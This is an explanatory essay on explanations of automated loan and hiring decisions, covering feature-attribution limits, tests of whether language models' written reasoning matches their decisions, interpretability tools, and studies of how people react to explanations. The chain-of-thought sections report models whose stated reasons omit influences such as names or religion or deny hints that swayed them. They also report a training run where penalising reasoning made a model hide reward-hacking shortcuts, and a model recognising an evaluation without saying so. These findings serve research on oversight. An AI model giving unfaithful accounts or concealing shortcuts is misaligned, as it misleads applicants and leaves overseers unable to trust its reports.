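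But most of the ambiguities described above arose with a formula of three inputs. Even with a formula that simple, the shares depend on the reference applicant, and there are many ways to get approved. The lender with two grounds for refusal had a rule that fits into one sentence. A readable formula also doesn't show that somebody typed in the wrong income.

Many researchers regard additive models, which apply a separate curve to each input and add up the results, as interpretable. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP can be uninformative even for these models if the curves may have any number of steps. A lender could fix this by publishing the curves, but telling applicants that its model is additive would not be enough.

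A simple formula can also be one of many that fit the data equally well. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied inputs that largely carry the same information, as income and the ratio of debt to income often do. They proved, and checked the proof by computer, that no ranking of such inputs by importance can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same when someone retrains the model, and put every input in order. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. The problem is especially severe for Lasso, a method for producing short formulas. Lasso tends to keep one of two overlapping inputs and drop the other, so income may be the main factor after one training run and missing after another.

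These results concern the importance of inputs across a whole model, not in one decision. A lender can still truthfully explain a refusal by citing the formula it used. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging each input's importance score over at least 25 models and reporting a tie between inputs whose order is unstable. But if the lender used only one model to assess an applicant, and that model did not use debt, reporting a tie between debt and another input would be misleading. The lender would do better to say which formula it used and to admit that an equally accurate one might have used different inputs.

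## Tests of whether language models' stated reasons match their decisions

A language model is a neural network trained to continue a text, and unlike a scoring formula, it can give reasons in words. Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with such a model, which decides each application and explains its decision. For the refused applicant it writes, "An income of 40,000 euros is modest, three years is a short time in a job, and the missed payment is a warning sign." This input-to-decision account is true only if those facts led to the refusal, and its fluent wording is no evidence that they did. The same model could have written just as fluently that the income is steady and the missed payment a minor lapse.

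### Reasons before and after the decision

A language model writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece with one calculation over everything written so far. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) compares the result of a single calculation to a snap answer, which can be good but mostly fails on complicated mathematics or programming. Developers therefore let models write down intermediate steps, which become part of the text used in the next calculation. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, and they call models trained to produce it reasoning models.

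If the lender's model first answers "refused" and gives its reasons only when asked, those reasons cannot have influenced the decision. They are new text that fits the word "refused". The model may rely on the same facts both times, but the procedure doesn't ensure that it does.

Reasons written before the decision can influence it, because the model uses them to produce the answer. But the model can also draw on the whole application, which has already shaped the reasoning. Suppose one applicant's name makes the model more likely to write "a warning sign", while another's makes it more likely to write "a minor lapse". If the first applicant is refused because of that reasoning, the name has swayed the decision without being mentioned in the text.

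In 2023, Lanham and colleagues devised four tests of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning at all. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises them. Suppose the lender gives the model its old formula, and the model writes "20 + 32 + 12 − 10 = 54" before refusing.

- Early answering: ask for a decision without any reasoning. If it is the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary.
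- Adding mistakes: change the 10 to a 1, so that the total becomes 63, and let the model continue from there. If the decision depends on the sum, it should change to an approval.
- Paraphrasing: reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. The decision should stay the same.
- Filler: replace the reasoning with meaningless symbols. If the decision survives, the model did not need the reasoning.

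The results varied by model and task. Even a perfect result would not rule out that a name influenced the decision, because three of these tests start from reasoning the model has already written, and early answering involves no reasoning.

### The basic test

To find an unmentioned influence, a tester has to go back to the inputs:

1. Give the model an application and record the decision and the reasons.
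2. Change one thing, such as the applicant's name, and run the application again.
3. Do this with many applications, and check whether the change moves decisions more often in one direction than in the other.
4. Where the decision changed, read the reasons to see whether they mention the thing that changed.

If changing an applicant's name changes the model's decisions but its stated reasons don't mention the name, the reasons are incomplete. They may still be true, because the missed payment cited in the letter may also have affected the decision. A tester can check each reason in the letter by changing that detail too, but nobody can list everything the letter might have left out.

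In 2023 Turpin and colleagues used this method on multiple-choice questions. They biased the questions, for instance by suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the options. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their written reasoning did not mention it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later tests in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" when a hint had demonstrably affected the answer.

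Other results are more encouraging or mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews an experiment by Chua and Evans in which three reasoning models, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. But the experiment used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which relied on models' tendency to agree with the user. Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles, and its reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A single faithfulness rate for a model can therefore mislead, because the rate depends heavily on the kind of hint used.

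Researchers also disagree about whether a model's failure to mention a hint shows that its stated reasoning is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to examine one answer first, and the model might then correctly report why it accepted that answer. This defence may work for exam questions, but it is much weaker for loan decisions. If an applicant's name changed the outcome, an explanation that omits this leaves out something the applicant needs to know, even if the other reasons are genuine.

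### Hiring and loan decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied the test to hiring. They gave models 111 real résumés from information technology and varied the names to signal a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With a bare description of the task, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men in every model tested.

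When GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet answered only yes or no, with details about Meta in the prompt, the racial gap was 6 to 9 points. It disappeared when they had to write out their reasoning first, but came back when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That last test used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone under the same instruction.

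Where a gap remained, Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the models' justifications, either by searching for keywords or by having GPT-4o review them. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the demographic signal on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never acknowledged that signal.

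The researchers studying hiring had to decide in advance to look for race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated that step in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. One language model read 30 sample applications and proposed features that might matter. Others wrote versions of each application with and without the feature, and checked whether the tested model's reasoning cited it. They called a feature's influence unverbalised if it shifted decisions significantly and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. They tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and loan decisions.

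In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that had the same finances and differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and approved the other. The stated reason for the rejection was that the ratio of debt to income was an insurmountable concern. The stated reason for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. An applicant who read the rejection would conclude that they had to reduce their debts.

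A single pair like this could be chance, since the researchers ran each version only once. Across all 2,500 invented applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 93 more changes in their favour than against them. The reported significance level implies that roughly 350 decisions changed, about 220 in their favour and 130 against. So religion, or something that went with it in the altered text, influenced the decisions as a group, but one changed decision can't show that religion settled that case. The model's reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

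The other unstated influences on loan decisions were of similar size. Five of the seven models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 points. The two Gemma models, from Google, favoured formally written applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points. The effect of tone matters for recourse because an applicant might get a different answer by rewriting the application more formally, but would never learn that from a letter that explained the decision by income.

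Reasoning that mentions more factors is not always more informative. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, cited one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok often added that such facts were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues counted this as a mention, so their method would drop the feature even if it had affected the decision. The way to check a claim that a fact played no role is to change the fact and see whether the decision changes.

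Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair, and a changed name can signal more than ethnicity. A third of the influences they detected had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. But when they tested their method by secretly instructing one model to favour certain features and leave them out of its reasoning, the method found 34 of the 40 instructions.

Their results also count against relying on reasoning training to solve the problem. In loan decisions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had as many unverbalised influences as a comparable model without that training, although the influences differed. Chua and Evans tested openly worded hints in exam questions, so this result doesn't directly contradict theirs. A remark in the prompt that the user favours answer B is much easier to notice than the cumulative effect of an applicant's name on how serious a debt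 seems.

### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often cannot say what influenced them. In one study, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in such situations report plausible causes of their choices, often the same ones an outsider would guess, rather than observing the real causes. Their reports are accurate when the real cause is also the plausible one.

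This closely resembles the loan cases. Debt is a plausible reason to refuse a loan, so a model trained on human writing readily produces a paragraph about debt. Human loan officers presumably do the same, and a lender could fairly ask why a machine should meet a stricter standard.

Doshi-Velez and Kortz expected AI systems to avoid this human weakness, but they had in mind a separate explanation system. The weakness returns when the lender asks the model itself for reasons. The lender still has an advantage over researchers who study people. They mostly have to compare groups, because nobody can make a loan officer forget an application and judge it afresh under a different name. The lender can run a stored application through the same model a hundred times under each name. A clear difference in approval rates would be evidence about this applicant, which the 2,500 single runs could not provide.

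### When a task cannot be done without written reasoning

Language models can easily screen a résumé or form an impression of a borrower from three facts, so their written reasoning may contribute little to these decisions. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on demanding tasks that a model can only solve step by step. Emmons and colleagues (2025), whom Arcuschin and colleagues cite, similarly distinguish reasoning that serves as computation from reasoning that serves as rationalisation.

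Suppose two people apply for a mortgage together and already have five loans that end on different dates. If a model needs to write out the repayments year by year to work out what they can afford, those lines contain information the decision requires. An auditor can check them for errors, and can change a figure to see whether the decision changes accordingly.

But even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach a decision, that reasoning can leave out something that affected the decision. After correctly working out that the couple would have 900 euros a month left, the model still has to judge whether that is enough, and their names could influence this judgment without the text mentioning them. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence that a model used a piece of information than that it didn't. For instance, it could show that the lender's model counted a missed payment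 that belongs to someone else.

The argument also weakens as models improve, because a task that one model can solve only by writing out its steps may not require the next model to do so. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models of solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

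Training can also make reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any model the company released, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words to do with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while features of solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

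Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the part of the process that assigned penalties no longer had access to the reasoning. This suggests that the penalty on the text caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the other run. Dragan and Popa (2026) gave this result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

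It was one small run and did not involve decisions about people, but a lender could easily make the same mistake. If compliance staff object whenever the model's reasoning mentions an applicant's neighbourhood, and the supplier trains the model until the mentions stop, the neighbourhood may still affect decisions. The lender's letters would no longer mention it, and the lender would be less likely to discover the problem.

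### Reading reasons from a model's internal activity

Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity instead of what it writes. A language model processing an application represents it as long lists of numbers, called activations, which might contain traces of an influence that the text omits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate activations into ordinary sentences using two modified copies of the model. One copy receives an activation and describes it in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for a close match, on the assumption that a description must contain much of an activation's information if the activation can be rebuilt from it. The technical paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni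 and colleagues, 2026), reports that the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

The descriptions sometimes include information that the model's own text leaves out. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, they indicated in 16% of cases that the model was treating the situation as a test, though the model never wrote this in its reasoning. In conversations with real users, the figure was below 1%. Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motivation and set an automated auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% without them.

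Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions reflect something the model uses by examining how Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyme. At the end of the first line, the description already referred to a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted the edited description back into an activation and used the difference to adjust the model's calculation. The verse changed accordingly about half the time.

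The descriptions can be wrong, which is their main weakness. They sometimes mention details that are not in the original text, such as a white jacket in the prompt for the rhyme. Anthropic's researchers found that the general theme is usually right even when the specifics are not, so they look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other means. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* attributes the errors to training, which rewards a good reconstruction and does not require an accurate account. An applicant would care about why the model refused the application, and a false statement about that is much harder to catch than a false detail about the application, which can be checked by reading it.

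Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present early results for an improved version of another technique, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. By December 2026, according to Lindsey, Anthropic was monitoring models in use with systems based on tools that turn a model's activity into text, but the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If Anthropic doesn't rely on these tools alone to catch dangerous behaviour, a lender has little basis for quoting their output in a refusal letter.

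Descriptions of a model's internal activity could still help a lender decide where to look. If a description of the activity during a loan refusal mentioned that the applicant's name sounds foreign, this would not show that the name affected the decision, because a model can represent a fact without using it. Karvonen and Marks tested whether models use such information. In four openly available models, they found the directions in the activations that distinguish race and gender, and shifted every activation to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps in interview rates mostly fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5. The method also reduced gaps that arose when a résumé had no name but mentioned a historically Black college. This is stronger evidence than any description, but producing it requires access to the model's internals, whereas running the application again under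 another name requires only permission to submit it.

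## Experiments on people who receive explanations

Researchers test how explanations affect people by showing them the same decision with different explanations, or with none, and comparing their reactions. A lender can check that its letter explaining a decision is true and still not know how the letter affects the reader. Researchers measure at least five kinds of reaction, and an explanation can improve one while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

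| Outcome | How to measure it with the refused applicant |
|---|---|
| Felt fairness | Ask how fair the refusal seems, or the way the lender reached it |
| Felt understanding | Ask whether the applicant understands why the lender refused |
| Tested understanding | Ask whether an income of 45,000 euros would have been enough (it would not) |
| Acceptance | See whether the applicant goes along with the refusal |
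| Spotting an error | Put somebody else's missed payment in the file and see whether the applicant notices and objects |

In their 2017 definition, Doshi-Velez and Kortz wanted an explanation to let an observer tell how far an input influenced the output, so an experiment should test whether people understand that influence. They also valued explanations as a way to find errors, so an experiment can fairly test whether people spot them. The definition does not require an applicant to find a refusal fair or to accept it.

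Many experiments do not involve the people affected by a decision. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li, Peters and colleagues, 2026) reviews 107 papers with experiments on users. Much of this research concerns people who get advice from a system and then make the decision themselves. For example, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests software that suggests changes to hospital shift plans. The nurses and planners mostly liked the explanations, but the explanations had no significant effect on how often they accepted the advice or how confident they were. A refused borrower who finds an explanation unconvincing can only complain or go elsewhere, while a planner can ignore the advice.

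### Reasons make decisions seem fairer

In *Rejected by an AI?* (2025), Malin, Fleiß and colleagues asked 921 people to imagine that an employer had turned them down for a job. Either a human recruiter or an AI system had made the decision, and some of the rejection letters included an explanation that compared the applicant with other candidates on objective criteria. People who read an explanation rated the outcome, the process and their personal treatment as fairer, and were more willing to recommend the employer. Explanations raised the ratings whether a human or an AI had decided, though Malin and colleagues had expected them to improve the perceived fairness of the outcome more when they came from a human, because many people distrust automated decisions.

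Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, ran a larger experiment on decisions by public authorities. Their 4,250 participants matched the German population aged 18 to 69 in age, gender and education. Everyone read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move to another reception centre, a mother who wanted a daycare place, and a student who had applied for a master's course. For each participant, either officials or an automated system made all three decisions, and the reasons took one of five forms:

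- no reason at all
- a statement that the decision followed the "applicable regulations", which the researchers called a placebo
- the general criteria for such decisions
- the criteria, plus an account of how they led to the result in this case (a causal explanation)
- the criteria, plus a counterfactual explanation

Each of the ten groups had 408 to 436 people. Overall, participants rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones. Reasons about the individual case led to higher fairness ratings than either no reasons or more formal, abstract ones. They raised the ratings of automated decisions more than those of human decisions, which narrowed the gap between the two and in some cases effectively closed it.

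Participants who received case-specific reasons also received the general criteria, so they had more to read. Henning and Langenbach expected the effect to come mainly from the additional information. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate the benefit of discussing someone's own case from the benefit of saying more.

In both experiments, the researchers wrote the reasons themselves, and a reader cannot tell whether such a reason is true. High fairness ratings are therefore no evidence of faithfulness. A letter that cites a missed payment would presumably seem just as fair if no payment had been missed.

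### Fair information and a fair process

People can think that a lender informed them properly and still object to how it decides. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, measured the two separately. They told 267 people about Kim, an invented customer whose bank had refused a loan, and varied four things:

- Explanation: participants saw either just the list of information the bank had asked for, or also the weight of each item and the changes that would have led to approval.
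- Human oversight: the system decided alone, or a bank employee checked cases in which it had low confidence.
- Contestation: Kim could not contest the refusal, could object and send new information to the same system, or could ask a different person to decide again.
- Stakes: the loan was for a house or a holiday.

Together these made 24 versions, and each participant saw one. The effect sizes below are partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings associated with one factor after excluding the variation associated with the other factors. Researchers conventionally call 0.01 small and 0.14 large.

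Explanations had a large effect on ratings of the information Kim received (0.22). The right to contest had a large effect on ratings of the process (0.14). Human oversight had no detectable effect on those ratings, and the data were about seven times more likely if it had no effect than if it had one. The stakes did not change the effect of explanations.

Part of the effect of explanations comes from how it was measured. Participants rated whether the bank had given thorough, reasonable, tailored and understandable information, and only some of them had seen much information. When Yurrita and colleagues analysed the four ratings separately, the effect was largest for thoroughness (0.29) and smallest for whether the information would help Kim understand the decision (0.07). So participants noticed the extra information, but were less sure that it would help Kim.

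Ratings of the process also predicted overall fairness better than ratings of the information did, with a coefficient of 0.87 compared with 0.27. A lender that wants to seem fair might gain more from a proper appeals procedure than from a better letter. But this is a correlation, and participants who already thought the bank was fair may have given higher ratings on everything.

### The style of an explanation

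If people like explanations, lenders will want to know which kind to send. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four styles in three studies. For the invented lender, the four might read:

- Input influence: "Income (++), time in job (+), missed payment (−−)."
- Sensitivity: "With 47,500 euros, we would have approved the loan."
- Case-based: "A past customer with 41,000 euros, three years in the job and one missed payment did not repay."
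- Demographic: "We approve 30% of applicants who earn what you earn."

In the first study, 19 people in a British city thought aloud about 15 invented cases, all with bad outcomes: refused loans, missed promotions, more expensive car insurance, frozen bank accounts and lost seats on overbooked flights. Some objected to any judgment based on statistics about other people. Others accepted a refusal more readily if the explanation offered a realistic alternative, such as asking for a smaller loan.

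The second study divided 325 people into five groups of 65. Four groups each saw 12 cases with a single style of explanation, and the fifth saw 12 cases with no explanation. The style significantly affected only whether people thought the process was fair, in the loan cases, and whether they thought the factors were appropriate. The published comparisons compare the four styles only with each other, so they do not show whether any style was better than no explanation.

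In the third study, 65 people read about individuals whom four lenders or four insurers had turned down, each company explaining its decisions in a different style. Style mattered more than in the second study. The reported statistics imply that it accounted for about 8% of the variation in how fair people found the process in the loan cases, up from about 3%. Case-based explanations got the lowest ratings, especially compared with sensitivity explanations. One participant in the first study had objected to case-based explanations, with good reason, because one person's failure does not mean that another will fail.

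Binns and colleagues suggested that people who keep seeing one style of explanation get used to it and pay more attention to the facts of the case. An applicant who gets a single letter similarly has nothing to compare it with, though someone who applies to several lenders may notice differences. Studies that show people several styles side by side and ask which they prefer therefore probably overestimate how much the choice of style matters to most applicants.

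Such preferences are still useful for deciding what to include. Before their main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues showed 58 people five explanations of a refused home loan. The most popular, with 43% of the choices, described both the influence of each input and the changes that would have led to approval. It was also the most popular for help in contesting the decision, but with only 29% of the choices.

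Olckers, Vidler and Walsh (2022), in *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?*, surveyed people who had recently applied for jobs through an Australian website. The survey was not an experiment, and the employers' decisions were not necessarily automated. When asked to choose one kind of content for a rejection letter, 39% wanted to know how their profile would have to change, 26% wanted the main factors, and 24% wanted the characteristics of the successful applicants. These choices resemble the three questions in the 2017 definition, about changed factors, main factors and differences between cases. In response to an open question, 13 people asked for the truth, honesty or the real reason, none of which a fairness rating measures.

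Only 141 of nearly 13,000 people who received the invitation completed the survey, and those who were angry about a rejection may have been more likely to reply. The respondents wanted explanations, but 44% said they would pay nothing for an ideal one, and the comments suggest that many thought the employer owed them one in return for the work of applying.

### Feeling informed and being informed

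Explanations can also make people feel that they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants rated charts that showed how an AI system had reached its results, with and without an explanation written by a language model. The explanation raised their average rating of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, about a third of a standard deviation. Their trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The ratings do not measure whether participants read the charts more accurately.

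People also seem to confuse understanding a decision with approving of it. Participants in a loan-approval game often treated "understandable" decisions as "fair" ones, according to *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025). Binns and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between claiming to understand a decision and calling the process fair. They had not expected better understanding to go with a higher opinion of the decision's factors, since understanding can also reveal that a factor is inappropriate, but that correlation was also 0.40. Still, the refused applicant might understand exactly how much the missed payment counted against them and be angrier as a result.

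To test understanding, a researcher has to ask questions with right answers, such as what the system would do with a different applicant. The review by Reinhard and colleagues lists such tests alongside questionnaires in which people rate their own understanding. It includes evidence that explanations can help people understand what an AI system can and cannot do, but also a study by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped only people who knew the subject. For example, a debt adviser may learn a lot from the explanation "one missed payment: −10", but a first-time borrower may not know whether ten points is a lot.

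Yurrita and colleagues found weak evidence of the opposite pattern for felt fairness. Explanations raised ratings of the information most among participants who said they knew little about AI. If both patterns hold for borrowers, the people most satisfied with a letter may learn the least from it. But the two results come from different tasks, and the loan experiment did not test what participants had learned.

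### Spotting mistakes

People can understand a system and still miss its mistakes. In a study that Reinhard and colleagues discuss, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that too much information stopped people from noticing a model's errors, even when they could predict its behaviour. Other studies conflict on how well explanations help people spot errors. Lee and Chew found that counterfactuals helped both experts and laypeople avoid relying too much on an AI system, and were suitable for identifying wrong advice. Rader and colleagues found explanations less effective for checking whether a system's output was correct.

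Few of the experiments in the review measured error detection, and those that did mostly counted how often people rejected wrong advice. That requires judging whether the model's conclusion suits the case, whereas the applicant with somebody else's missed payment in the file has to recognise a false fact about their own life. The applicant's task may be much easier, provided that the letter mentions the missed payment.

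The experiment about Kim comes closer to the applicant's position because it included a right to contest. That right did not add more to the perceived fairness of the process when the decision was explained than when it was not. The data were about 13 times more likely if there was no such combined effect than if there was one. The experiment did not test whether explanations help people appeal, because participants only read that Kim could object and did not have to write an objection or find a mistake themselves.

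Participants also rated Kim's chance to have a say negatively, even when an appeal was available. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was −1.84 without an appeal and rose to −0.81 with an appeal to the same system and −0.65 with an appeal to another person.

### Judging an explanation by the decision it improves

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, proposed valuing an explanation by how much it improves a decision that somebody has to make. The researcher first specifies the possible states of the world, how likely each is, what the person can do, and how good each action would be in each state. In simplified notation, the value of some information is

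value to an ideal reasoner = R(with the information) − R(without it)

where R is the best average result that anyone could achieve. The value to real people is

behavioural value = B(with the explanation) − B(without it)

where B is the average result that people actually achieve in an experiment. The ideal figure shows how much there was to gain, and the behavioural figure shows how much of it people got.

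Suppose the invented lender refuses 100 people who have never missed a payment. Ten of them should have had the loan, but their files contain somebody else's missed payment. The other 90 earn too little or have not been in their jobs long enough. None of the applicants knows the formula or can tell from their own circumstances which group they are in. Complaining costs each person 50 euros in time and trouble. A complaint succeeds only if the file is wrong, and the loan is then worth 400 euros to the applicant.

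- With no explanation, 100 complaints would bring in 10 × 400 = 4,000 euros and cost 5,000, a loss of 10 euros per person. The best choice is not to complain, so R = 0.
- With a letter that lists any missed payments on file, the ten can see that the entry is not theirs. If only they complain, they gain 10 × (400 − 50) = 3,500 euros, so R = 35 euros per refused applicant.
- With a letter that states only the income each person would have needed, R is still 0, as long as the amounts look much the same in both groups. Nobody learns anything about the file.

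For this decision, then, the letter about missed payments is worth 35 euros and the letter about income is worth nothing, although both are true. The letter about income could be the more useful one for someone deciding whether to look for better-paid work.

Real people will not do as well as the ideal reasoner. Suppose that without an explanation ten people complain at random, one with a wrong file and nine with correct files. Together they gain 350 euros and lose 450, an average of −1 euro across all 100 people. With the letter about missed payments, six of the ten people with wrong files notice the error and complain, and so do two people with correct files. The total is 6 × 350 − 2 × 50 = 2,000 euros, or an average of 20 per person. The behavioural value of the letter is 20 − (−1) = 21 euros per person, out of an ideal 35.

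Suppose the lender adds a paragraph about how carefully it checks its records, and this persuades three of the six not to complain. The average falls from 20 euros to 9.50, though ratings of fairness might well go up.

Guo and colleagues also proved that an explanation has no value to an ideal reasoner who already has the case's inputs and the model's prediction, because an explanation computed from these adds no information. Explanations in their setting help only because people fail to make full use of the information they have. The refused applicant, by contrast, knows their own history but has not seen the file, so even an ideal reasoner in their place could learn something from the letter.

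The method can show in advance that an experiment is unlikely to find a large effect. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which an AI system helped people judge whether product reviews were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. People's own judgments already reflected almost all the useful information in the explanations, so the explanations could add little. In another study, people were bad at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own, and explanations raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points.

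The hardest part of applying this to loans is deciding what counts as a good result. The figures of 50 and 400 euros are invented, and an applicant may also care about being treated honestly, which has no obvious price. A lender could also choose a different goal, such as reducing complaints, and the reassuring paragraph would then score well under the same method. Guo and colleagues suggest testing a range of goals when the right one is unclear.

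### Explanations with nothing in them

Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI system raised people's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13). Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 10). Random highlights carry no information about the system, so most of the benefit may have come from something else, such as reading more carefully.

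Researchers call an explanation without real content a placebo explanation. For example, a lender might write, "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria." *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) cites early research suggesting that such statements can satisfy people about as much as informative ones. It argues that comparing an explanation with no explanation is a flawed test, because almost any explanation that is not obviously false will do better than none.

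The criticism applies to Malin and colleagues, who compared one kind of explanation with none, but less to Henning and Langenbach, who included a placebo and found that reasons about the individual case did better than formal, abstract ones. The content of an explanation does seem to matter to people, at least when they think about a daycare place or a university course.

An explanation can also make a decision process seem fairer without describing that process. In experiments from 2001 that Malin and colleagues set out to extend, Gilliland and colleagues varied the reasons given in letters rejecting job applicants. In some letters, the reason was that the successful candidate was better qualified, which has nothing to do with how the employer ran the selection. People given this reason rated the process as fairer, which the researchers had not expected. A lender could likewise make its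 procedure seem fairer by saying how many good applicants it has.

### Imagined refusals and real ones

Participants in the experiments by Binns, Yurrita, and Henning and Langenbach read a few paragraphs and answered questions, and none of them lost a loan or a university place. Half of those who read about Kim finished within eight minutes. Someone who has lost a house over a decision has more reason to study the letter explaining it, but also to reject the explanation.

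Yurrita and colleagues had a good reason to invent Kim, because people tend to call a decision fair when it favours them, and judging a stranger's case reduces that bias. But participants who judge Kim's case are not disappointed by the decision, do not know the finances first-hand and have no chance to recognise a false entry. Binns and colleagues acknowledged that their participants faced no real consequences and could not ask for a human review, and that their samples did not represent the general population.

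These designs are typical of the experiments reviewed by Reinhard and colleagues, most of which took place online. Many used mock-ups or written scenarios instead of a working AI system, which lets researchers control how accurate the system appears but means that participants never encounter a real system's errors. Few were field experiments. Even where researchers did measure performance, the results are inconsistent. Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* pooled data on 4,589 participants because some earlier studies had found improvements and others no effect or harm. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier work that explanations can affect people's opinions and behaviour in ways that run counter to objective performance.

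Some research involves real decisions. Gilliland and colleagues' work on rejection letters included a field experiment, although people, not machines, had made the decisions. Olckers and colleagues mention earlier studies in which rejected applicants learned how their test scores compared with those of successful applicants. This made the process seem fairer to them but damaged their view of themselves. Rollwagen and colleagues describe a study by Shia and colleagues of an AI system that drew up shift plans for 156 nurses. Nurses who engaged more with its explanations were more satisfied, but satisfied nurses may have been more willing to read them.

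The experiments on Kim, job applicants and public authorities also leave open whether people are better served by an account of the decision or by a justification. Henning and Langenbach came closest to testing this, since some of their participants saw only the general criteria and others also saw how these applied to the case, but nobody read a defence of the criteria. To compare the two, a lender could send some refused applicants the inputs and the sum, others its reasons for the rule, and others both. It could then count how many people with a wrong entry in their file got it corrected, which a fairness rating does not measure.

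## Interviews with affected people about what they want to know

Interviews let people ask their own questions, which may reveal needs that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. In an experiment, researchers decide what an explanation contains and participants react to it, so someone who would rather know who approved the threshold of 60 can only give the letter about missed payments a low rating. But interviews usually involve too few people to show how common a need is.

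### Two sets of interviews

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people to vote on whether to adopt a system, as if in a small referendum. They recruited participants through a job agency and in an apartment complex whose residents are mostly retired. Twelve considered the Austrian employment agency's system for rating jobseekers, for which Kolářová and Schmude drafted information sheets. One of these twelve decided not to vote. The other twelve voted on a wristband for older people that raises an alarm when the wearer falls and records sleep, movement and eating habits for the care service.

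Before voting, participants had 15 minutes to ask a researcher anything they liked, then another 15 minutes with a list of suggested questions from AI developers and designers. Schmude and colleagues sorted all the questions into four categories.

| Category | Questions asked | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 69 | What is the system for? Who is responsible for it? |
| Use | 89 | How does it fit into the organisation's work? Can you shower with the wristband? |
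| Data | 43 | Where do the data come from? Are they safe? |
| Specifications | 187 | Which facts does the system consider, and why? What mistakes is it likely to make? |

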